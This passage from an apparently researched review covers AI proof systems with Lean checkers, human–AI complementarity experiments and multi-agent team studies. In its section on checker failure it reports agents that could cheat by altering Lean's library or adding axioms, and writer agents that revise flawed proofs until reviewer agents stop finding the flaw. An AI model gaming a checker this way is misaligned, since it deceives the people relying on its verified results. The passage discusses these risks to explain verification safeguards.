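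GPT-4's suggestions helped the engine solve only one more problem, so pairing two different agents was not enough by itself. AlphaGeometry's language model was first trained on 100 million artificial theorems that the engine had proved, then specialised in constructions. Without the first stage of training, the system solved 21 problems. Trinh and colleagues point out that a construction's usefulness depends on what the particular engine can do with it, so the proposer benefits from training on that engine's proofs.

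The proposer did not have to be a language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reached gold-medal level with a better hand-designed rule, which favours points where several lines or circles happen to meet. The system still separated proposing constructions from deducing their consequences.

### When one part improves

AlphaGeometry's advantage over general models did not last. At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind used a successor to AlphaGeometry for geometry alongside AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes AlphaProof's 2024 performance as silver-medal level. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, solved five of the six olympiad problems, including the geometry problem, in ordinary language and without a geometry engine. The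 engine had made up for GPT-4's unreliable deduction, a weakness the newer model did not have.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports a similar result for open problems. Adamczewski gave single language models a few basic tools, including Lean, and set them 492 unproved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147. AlphaProof Nexus, the elaborate system that Tsoukalas and colleagues used for their Erdős proofs, had settled 44 of the same conjectures at a similar cost per solved conjecture. In that system, Gemini agents revise a shared pool of unfinished proofs, AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps, and other Gemini agents rank the drafts.

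The single agents used models two or three months newer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. A cleaner test kept the models the same and let them delegate work to subagents and store notes. This did not change the number of conjectures solved.

But all these agents kept the checker. A better proposer may not need a team of helpers, but people still need a reason to believe what it has written. Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, a proof checker is therefore useful even when the model performs well.

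### How the checker can fail

The theory assumes that a prover may cheat in any way it can, and Adamczewski took the same precaution with language models. An agent with access to its own copy of Lean could alter the library, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the desired result as an axiom. Adamczewski therefore sent only the text of each proof to a clean copy of Lean on a separate system, and compared the statement with the original. A second checking program later rejected submissions on five conjectures whose formal statements were defective and accepted two submissions that had exhausted the first program's resources, so Claude's total fell from 147 to 144.

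Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it receives, so someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that agents sometimes wrote proofs that Lean accepted but that established a weaker theorem than the intended one, and other agents or people had to catch these.

Language models are much less dependable checkers than Lean. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which agents write up mathematical arguments and reviewer agents must approve them. When the writers can't fix a flawed argument, they occasionally revise it until the reviewers can no longer find the flaw, even though the argument is still wrong. At other times the writers and reviewers never agree, and the revisions degenerate into made-up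 reasoning.

More rounds of writing and review can make an undetected error more likely, because the writers have more chances to produce one that the reviewers miss. In an interactive proof, by contrast, more rounds make cheating harder because the prover faces a new random challenge each time.

### Who did what in recent mathematics

In one of the best-documented collaborations of 2026, the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the same system a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open questions about groups. In algebra, a group is a set of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. A presentation describes a group by listing generators and the equations, or relations, that they satisfy. The problem is to determine whether every finite group has a presentation in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite.

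Zheng and colleagues report that the system set one group of agents to prove the statement and another to disprove it. In one of these groups, a programming agent found some presentations without the desired property, and the coordinator recognised that these did not settle the question. During review, a reviewer agent noticed a method that might prove the statement true. The agents wrote it up, but a reviewer found a gap they could not close.

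Lackenby read the rejected draft, thought its strategy "really, really clever" and saw how to fill the gap. *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (Lackenby, 2026) shows that the troublesome case can arise only for cyclic groups, which are groups generated by a single element, and deals with them separately. The system confirmed the repair and wrote it up. Lackenby then generalised the theorem, and the paper's referee suggested a further extension.

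One of the reviewer agents went beyond checking the work and suggested the method that succeeded. Lackenby's part looks like a hint that helps a stuck solver finish, except that the solver had already supplied most of the proof. Nobody reran the system to see whether it would have closed the gap by itself, and nobody knows how long Lackenby would have needed without the draft.

Two months later, *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) presented solutions to eight other problems from the collection. Aristotle, an AI system that works with Lean, found the proof strategies without human guidance on the mathematics. Such guidance is evidently not always needed, but these were different problems, so the result does not show that Lackenby's help was unnecessary.

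The scores do not show how much the co-mathematician's team structure adds either. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the system solved 23 of 48 (48%) without human help, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. But the system had up to 48 hours per problem, its own search and programming tools, and unlimited tokens, whereas the base model's runs had a token limit. A single Gemini agent with the same tools, time and token allowance might have closed much of the gap.

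Google DeepMind's December result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture involved a larger team. The conjecture concerns class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in certain extended number systems. For each odd prime ℓ, it predicts the average number of elements in these groups that give zero when ℓ copies are added together. In number systems called imaginary quadratic fields, the predicted average is 2. Mathematicians proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they had not even shown that the average was finite.

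新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, retells the paper's own account of who did what:

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Cogentic, a team of agents on an internal Gemini 4 | found the proof for ℓ = 5, in three main advances |
| The research team | urged Cogentic on from a bound to the exact value |
| Carlo Pagano | drew a general method for all odd primes out of the finished proof |
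| Cogentic again | used that method to reprove the 1971 theorem and prove a related result |
| Aletheia2, a second agent system | used it to improve a bound for ℓ = 7 |
| Cogentic with Lean | formalised and checked the main theorems of both papers |

One of Cogentic's ideas is to replace a hard condition of degree five with two linked conditions of degree three, which mathematicians understand much better. The condition 5x = 0 becomes the pair 2x = y and 2y = −x, which is equivalent because substituting the first equation into the second gives 4x = −x.

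In Cogentic, several agents write proofs in parallel and two sets of reviewers look for mistakes. One set examines each draft separately, and the other compares drafts from the same round to find mistakes they share, which is a sensible precaution when the writers all run on the same model. If a draft fails, the system permanently records any intermediate results that pass a further check. The agent that assigns the work may not favour any mathematical approach.

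Radar Digital reports that the laboratory credits Cogentic with both the initial discovery and the later advances. According to 新智元, Pagano understood the core of the argument only after Cogentic had finished it, so Pagano's guidance for ℓ = 5 seems to have been more about what to aim for than how to prove it. The exchange had its clearest effect afterwards, when the agents received Pagano's general version, which led to new theorems. Neither account compares Cogentic with a single Gemini 4 agent on the same budget, so we don't know how much the team structure contributed.

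The proposer and the checker can also be models from different companies. For *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all the mathematics of the first version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed it, independently repeated the relevant computations and drafted the manuscript. The human author then checked every line and rewrote most of the paper. It is unclear from the description whether Claude caught any errors that a second copy of GPT-6.1 Sol would have missed.

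In other cases, parties that never worked together contribute one after another. In *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000*, Kimura (2026) extracted an explicit numerical bound from an argument that OpenAI had released. Combining this bound with existing tables and an earlier mathematician's method for excluding large cases gave a complete list of 16,453,493 number systems. The previous complete list stopped at class number 100. Two independent versions of Lean's core checking program accepted the Lean proofs of the two new steps.

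Formal checking is also becoming easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude took about eleven days to write a complete Lean proof of the theorem, whose original proof is famously long and difficult. But people still need time to understand a proof. AI-generated proofs already appear to extend the elliptic-curve paper's classification to degrees 7, 8, 9 and 10, but its author plans to publish those for degrees 7 to 9 only after fully understanding and verifying them.

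## People and AI systems working together

Lackenby and Pagano each added to what a team of agents had produced, but nobody measured how far the people or the agents would have got alone. Researchers who study simpler tasks have often measured this, which lets them distinguish help from complementarity. An AI system helps a person if the person does better with it than without it. The two are complementary if together they do better than the person alone and better than the AI alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, define complementarity as outperforming "either humans alone or AI systems alone". This has to mean outperforming both, since it is easy to outperform the weaker partner.

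Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe two tasks from one study that show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People were better at both identifying birds and finding fake reviews when they had help from the AI. Only the bird-watchers and their AI were complementary, meaning that together they did better than either did alone. The AI was better at finding fake reviews without a person involved.

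Complementarity requires less than an emergent ability does. A program could combine a person's answer with an AI's answer and get a better result than either, even if the person and the AI never communicated.

### Chess with programs

The best-known claim of complementarity comes from freestyle chess, in which players may use any help they like. The PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament of 2005 began with a qualifier for about 50 teams from twenty countries, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Grandmasters and leading computer teams joined in the next round. (ChessBase also sells Fritz, one of the programs the winners used.)

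Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the Freestyle Chess Tournament using three ordinary computers and four chess programs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, around 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower would be expected to score about 0.3% of the points in unaided games, so the amateurs' own chess cannot explain the win. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong human partner. Some people suspected that a top grandmaster was secretly helping the amateurs. Garry Kasparov, who had started freestyle chess contests, said he had not been involved and pointed out that the rules would have allowed such help.

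All four semi-finalists were people working with computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware, had gone out before the quarter-finals. So it is fairly well documented that people with programs could beat the strongest machines in the field that year. It is much less clear how much the two amateurs added to their own programs, because nobody entered the same four programs without them. A simple automatic rule for choosing among the programs' moves might have done as well, and luck can strongly affect the result of a four-game final.

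Two years later, computers playing alone had at least partly caught up. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor computer playing alone came first in the qualifier of the sixth tournament, which had 112 participants, but only sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich won, working with Iweta Rajlich, an international master and an expert on one of the openings.

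The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2007 are weak evidence for the common view that people contributed less as programs improved. By 2007, a machine could outscore mixed teams in one event and lose to them in the next. Programs have become far stronger since then, and people may well add nothing to them now, but these tournaments cannot establish that.

### What experiments had found by 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. Those 74 were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments and 370 effects. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

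| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks of choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person was the better partner | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

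On average, AI helped people, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better on creative tasks than on choices. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it was based on only 34 effects, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

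Results differed most by which partner was stronger. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the result depended on whether that person knew when to accept it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better judges of when to trust it. The hotel and bird experiments, which used the same set-up and equally accurate AIs, fit this idea. If the partners' mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds, about 14 or 15 points above the better partner in each case. With the AI's help, people scored nine points above the better partner on the birds, but four points below the AI on the reviews.

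The average loss also reflects what researchers chose to study. About 85% of the effects came from tasks that involved choosing among options, and in most of those tasks both partners made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned each partner particular subtasks in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular combination.

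Vaccaro and colleagues included a study only if it reported scores for the person alone and the AI alone. This is a more serious limitation for the question of emergent abilities because, as they acknowledge, it leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot perform at all without the other. Those tasks would be the clearest candidates for emergent abilities.

### Learning when to trust the AI

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them whether its answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included feedback. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers.

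In studies where the AI explained its answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 without feedback, and better by 0.30 with feedback. The loss is well established, but the gain is uncertain because its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so, as Berger and colleagues note, something else about the studies that used it may account for the difference. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Their analysis gives a reason to doubt that the average loss is permanent, but it does not show how to remove it.

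### Pooling diagnoses without discussion

The simplest way to avoid misplaced trust is to keep people and AI apart and let a program combine their answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,133 written medical cases. It combined 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians with the answers of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Neither group had access to the other's answers.

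Each physician and each model listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. A program matched different names for the same disease, then scored each diagnosis by dividing the weight of the physician or model by the diagnosis's place on their list. It added the scores across lists, and the diagnosis with the highest total became the collective diagnosis. The weights were based on the accuracy of each model, and of physicians as a group, on a separate set of cases. Suppose a model with weight 0.6 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and a physician with weight 0.5 lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 0.6 and the clot scores 0.6/2 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the collective diagnosis is the clot.

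The five models combined did better than 85% of the physicians. Adding one physician's answer to any single model's still improved the result, because physicians and models fail on different cases. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians did in 55% to 65%. When both were wrong, two models chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. A physician gained more from combining answers with either of the two best models than with another physician.

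This is good evidence of complementarity on an open-ended task with tens of thousands of possible answers. The gain comes entirely from aggregation, so it is not an emergent ability. It may also be smaller in hospitals. The editors of the collection may have favoured instructive cases, and Zöller and colleagues regard their improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses, and these data don't show whether physicians would catch as many of the remaining errors.

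### Answering questions with a chatbot

In most of the older experiments, people saw a finished recommendation and could not ask about it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied what happens when people can talk to the AI. They reanalysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning for ten cents per correct answer. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with a randomly assigned chat partner, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

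People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that Llama raised people's success rate by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. People working with either model also did better than people alone or that model alone. Earlier experiments tended not to find this advantage when the task was to choose among options, as it was here, or when the AI was stronger than the person, as GPT-4o was on average.

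However, the comparison with GPT-4o alone is uneven, because in a conversation the model could write more and a person could ask it to try again. With the same number of words and attempts, GPT-4o alone might have closed part of the gap. Both models are also well behind current ones, which would make far fewer mistakes for people to correct on questions like these.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

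Riedl and Weidmann wanted to know whether being good at answering questions and being good at using AI are the same skill. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty on a common scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann's model gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and gives each question a separate difficulty for each condition. It was clearly better than a model with a single ability per person at predicting answers that were not used in fitting.

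The two abilities had a correlation of 0.34. Three questions are very few for measuring solo ability, so the researchers also looked at people who had answered six alone, and among them the correlation was 0.64. Solo ability on one set of questions had a correlation of 0.82 with solo ability on another, where a perfectly stable trait would give 1. Some of the apparent separation between the two abilities may therefore be ordinary variation between question sets. The evidence supports two overlapping abilities better than two independent ones.

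Working with AI reduced the spread in people's ability by 59%, and an advantage in solo ability led to only about half as large an advantage with AI. Weaker participants gained most, partly because the strongest had little room to improve. Skill at collaborating helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. This suggests that good collaborators succeed more by getting right answers from the model and recognising them than by correcting its mistakes.

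### Questions the AI could not solve

Riedl and Weidmann separated the questions that each AI model could solve by itself from those it could not. People working with the AI improved on both kinds, which suggests they were not only copying its answers. A person with a 30% chance of solving a question alone would have about a 63% chance with the AI if the AI could solve it, and about a 49% chance if it could not. The people who gained most on one kind of question also tended to gain most on the other.

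However, the questions the model "could not solve" were those it got right in no more than half of its solo attempts. If the model succeeds on a question 40% of the time, it may well produce the right answer during a conversation, and the person can then copy it.

Another analysis in the study comes closer to ruling this out. It used 50 solo attempts by each model on every question to look at cases where the person and the model were each more likely than not to fail. The combination beat the more accurate partner by an estimated 4.6 points in those cases. People with well above average collaborative skill also exceeded the "truth wins" level, the score a pair would get if it were right whenever either partner was, by 7.0 points (interval 0.2 to 13.5). This is the best sign in the study of an answer that neither partner had at the start, but it depends on a statistical model and the interval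 only just excludes zero.

Riedl and Weidmann checked that their method does not find such gains everywhere. They applied it to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues from 2021, in which 1,621 people answered questions alone or with an AI that displayed its answer, its confidence and sometimes an explanation, but could not converse:

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law-school reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
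| Person alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Together | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change for people where the AI was right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change for people where the AI was wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

People with AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks, but they did worse than people alone on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong. The advantage on the law-school questions might also disappear with different questions, because there were only 20. By contrast, people who could chat with the AI improved even on questions that were difficult for the AI.

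This contrast exaggerates the value of conversation, because everyone in the 2021 experiment saw the same wrong answer on those 23 questions, while people chatting with GPT-4o or Llama about an "unsolvable" question may have seen a right one. The AI systems and the tasks also differed.

### Theory of mind

Riedl and Weidmann suspected that good collaborators are better at working out what information the AI has and what it still needs. To measure this, they had GPT-4.1 rate people's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as explaining one's own level of knowledge, asking the AI to justify an answer or suggesting that it might be wrong. People with higher scores did better with AI, but the scores did not reliably predict how well people did alone. The AI's replies were also better when a person's messages showed more theory of mind than was usual for that person.

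The evidence is weaker than this summary implies. The estimated link with solo performance was 0.40 on the model's scale, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99, so a moderate link is quite possible. The estimated extra link when people worked with AI was 0.65, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26, but that interval included zero under some other reasonable statistical assumptions. A rating limited to reasoning about knowledge and beliefs gave a firmer result.

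The ratings also come from the same conversations whose success they are meant to explain. A clear prompt gets a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the model knows. Riedl and Weidmann reduced this problem by controlling for the length, effort and readability of the messages, and by rating each person's general tendency from their other questions. But they used GPT-4.1 to judge both the messages and the quality of the replies, and did not randomly assign people to think about the AI's point of view. They acknowledge that they have not shown that theory of mind causes the gains.

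### From better answers to synergy

Riedl and Rosas use these findings to argue that people and AI produce synergy in the information-theoretic sense. They try to show that neither unique nor redundant information can account for the gains:

1. On questions the AI cannot solve, its own answer says almost nothing about whether the pair will succeed. Its unique information is therefore close to zero.
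2. Under the minimum rule, redundant information cannot exceed what either source carries alone. On questions that are also hard for people, it too is close to zero.
3. People improve on questions that neither partner could solve alone, and ability with AI differs from solo ability. The gains are therefore not just the person's own knowledge.
4. What remains must be synergy.

This reasoning has a gap. If the AI fails on every question in the set, whether it is right never varies and so carries no information, alone or in combination. Restricting the analysis to these questions would therefore remove the synergy along with the AI's unique information. Riedl and Rosas could count everything the AI writes as its contribution, not just whether its solo answer is right. But a useful hint in that text might predict success by itself, and their first step gives no reason to think that this unique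 information is close to zero.

A rise in accuracy also does not measure an amount of information. If every pair answered every question correctly, there would be no uncertainty about the outcome for the decomposition to divide. The behavioural tests make simple copying a less likely explanation, but they do not give a lower bound on synergy, contrary to what Riedl and Rosas say.

Riedl and Weidmann avoid these problems by calculating synergy directly from 3,038 cases in which people answered a question alone and then again with AI. They find a small but reliable amount. Much of it may come from people choosing well between their own answer and the AI's. If people kept their own answer at a fixed rate regardless of who was right, the share of their own correct answers they kept and the share of the AI's correct answers they adopted would add up to 100% (for example, 60% and 40%). In the 1,395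 cases where the person and the AI disagreed, the two shares added up to 147%.

Knowing whose answer to take is a skill, and Riedl and Weidmann deliberately include it in what they call synergy. But it may not require a conversation, because a program given both answers and the person's confidence might choose just as well. Riedl and Weidmann did not test such a program.

### Did the AI only make people think again?

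A person who discusses a question with an AI also spends more time on it, and may remember something that didn't come to mind at first. The experiment did not include people who reconsidered the same question without AI. One group answered a second set of questions alone before getting the AI, and their performance fell slightly, so practice does not explain the gains. But these questions were new, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of reconsidering the same question.

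Riedl and Weidmann report that people whose messages showed no theory of mind gained nothing from the AI. If that is right, extra time cannot be the whole explanation, because those people also had time to think again. But the estimate is very imprecise and is consistent with either a substantial gain or a substantial loss.

Riedl and Rosas give a more general reply to this objection. They argue that if the AI draws out knowledge that the person could not otherwise express, that is synergy by definition, since the knowledge affects the outcome only when the two interact.

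That makes the criterion too generous. Suppose a program answers every message with "Are you sure? Explain your reasoning," and a student, while explaining, notices a mistake and corrects it. On this argument, the student and the program have synergy because the right answer appeared only through the interaction, even though a written note with the same words would have had the same effect. The mathematical decomposition is stricter and would give the program no synergy, because a reply that is always the same carries no information.

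Drawing out what a person already knows can still be part of an emergent ability if the content of the AI's replies matters, as it does when a hint helps someone who is stuck on a problem. To test this, researchers could give people the same questions and time under four conditions: thinking again alone, answering a fixed set of prompts, reading the model's replies to somebody else's question, and talking to the model normally. Researchers could conclude that the exchange itself helped only if people did better in the last condition than in each of the other three.

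### Only the person adapts

Riedl and Rosas infer that the collaboration was one-sided, with people adjusting to the AI but the AI not adjusting to them. Some people worked better with AI than others, but their advantage was about the same on easy and hard questions, and the researchers found no sign that particular people did unusually well on particular questions. If both sides had adapted, the researchers would expect the results to depend more on the combination of person and question.

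This argument is indirect, because nobody measured how the models' replies changed from person to person. Each participant also worked with only one model and answered each question with it once, so a special match between a person and a model can't be distinguished from luck. The harmful cases are stronger evidence. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6% of questions. In about two thirds of these cases, GPT-4o could have solved the question alone, so a more accurate model would not have prevented those mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann suggest training models to respond to what a user understands, and not only to be right more often.

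## Predicting what a group will be able to do

Riedl and Weidmann found that people's ability to answer questions alone only roughly predicts how well they do with an AI system. Predicting what a larger group will do from its members' individual results raises the same problem. Developers usually test AI models one at a time, often before anyone knows which other agents the models will work with. If these tests could predict what a group will do, nobody would need to test the group as well.

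### A general factor in human groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, general intelligence. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, they tested 192 groups of three to five people, and one factor accounted for about 43–44% of the variation in the groups' scores across tasks. Groups' scores on this factor correlated only weakly (0.15) with their members' average intelligence, which accounted for about 2% of the variation in those scores. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading other people's emotions.

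Members' skill at reading emotions can help predict what a group will be able to do, even if their intelligence is only weakly linked to it. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that one dominant factor explained 49% of the variation in groups' performance across tasks face to face and 41% online. Members' average score on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes predicted a group's score on this factor in both settings. However, the test may be too easy to distinguish reliably between most people.

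A factor of this size also promises less than it seems to. Suppose that groups take five tests, and that scores on any two of them have a correlation of 0.3. One factor then accounts for 44% of the variation, but a group's score on one test accounts for only 9% of the variation on another. (Five unrelated tests would give a figure of 20%.)

Woolley and colleagues' factor correlated 0.52 with success at computer checkers in one study and 0.28 with success at an architectural design task in the other. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the factor and separate tasks like these. Only four of the studies, covering 366 groups, had controlled for the members' own intelligence. Bates and Gupta, whom *High-performing teams* quotes, concluded that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences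 between groups. Estimates of 2% and 80% can hardly both be right for groups in general, so it remains unsettled whether the group factor measures anything beyond the members' intelligence.

### Which AI teams gain

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict when a team of AI agents would do better than a single agent. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, most with three working agents:

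- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Peers debate for three rounds.
- An orchestrator divides the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets its agents message one another.

The researchers ran these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. In the main experiment, each team consisted of copies of one model with the same tools. The average success rates for three of the arrangements were:

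| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Peer teams did slightly better than one agent at office work and web search. Averaged over all tasks and teams, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%).

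A plausible explanation for the extremes is that some tasks divide among agents better than others. A single agent making a diorite wall in Minecraft looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among different agents, although only the crafting had to be assigned to a particular agent, and spent much of its effort on messages. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another searches the news, because neither needs the other's results to begin.

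Kim and colleagues say they matched the teams' computing budgets to the single agents', but their own figures cast doubt on this. Single agents and orchestrated teams had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams' losses are therefore more convincing than their gains. The comparison with independent agents is also a weak test of exchange, because the independent agents' answers were joined without being compared, which is a poorer method than a simple vote.

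### How well the forecasts did

The researchers fitted an equation that estimates a success rate from properties such as the model's general ability, the number of tools, a single agent's success on the same tasks and the amount of communication in each arrangement. On configurations not used to fit it, the equation accounted for 37% of the variation in success rates. A simpler equation, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounted for 36%, so the coordination measurements barely improved the predictions.

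The full equation was better at ranking arrangements. It identified the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for predictions from ability alone. But these configurations involved the same models and tasks as the ones used for fitting.

It did worse with three newer models, which the researchers tested on web search. All three had the same general ability score, 75, slightly above the range of 42 to 71 in the original data, so the equation gave them identical forecasts:

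| Arrangement | Forecast | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent agents | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Peers | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Orchestrator | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation wrongly ranked the hybrid team first for all three models, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The best team improved on a single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each Gemini model. A general test of the members was therefore of little use for predicting how much a team would add.

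Kim and colleagues put most weight on a saturation effect. They report that once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents helps little or does harm. Part of this is arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds often has less left to gain. The statistical support is also weaker than they say. In a test that allows for the data coming from only six sets of tasks, the saturation term has a p-value of 0.105. The p-value of 0.004 they cite comes from the same test but is for the unsurprising finding that systems do better on tasks at which single agents do well. Still, the threshold fitted about 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work, so it may be a useful rule of thumb.

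Very little of this evidence concerns groups of different systems. Only 13 further configurations mixed models, and 12 of those used models from a single company. Mixed teams with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 points below teams made entirely of their stronger model, while mixed teams of peers averaged 2 points above. The one team with models from different companies, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 agents, scored 20 points below a team made entirely of the stronger model.

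The experiments do not point to a single best team size either. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while peer teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents developing web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. That result measures token use rather than performance, however, and total token use kept rising as the teams grew.

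### Biases that single agents do not show

A group can also develop preferences that its members do not show when researchers test them alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if not. The agents remembered only their last five meetings, and their prompts did not mention a larger group. With all four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter.

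Testing agents individually was sometimes enough to predict which letter the population would settle on. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they strongly preferred A from the start, and the population settled on it.

When the choice was between Q and M, the choices of single agents did not predict the group's bias. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B named M first in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference, but populations of them favoured M. The bias arose from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third meeting, the average chance of choosing M was 56.3%. As more agents chose M, choosing it succeeded more often, and the bias grew.

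Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, concludes from this study that one could "inspect every agent and miss the preference" that comes to govern the group. This is true if one inspects only agents with empty memories. But the researchers traced the bias by testing single agents with different histories, so a thorough tester could have found it in advance and simulated what followed. Testing every history gets much harder as the number of letters grows. Five remembered meetings can go in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways with two letters, which is manageable, but in 100⁵, or ten billion, ways with ten letters.

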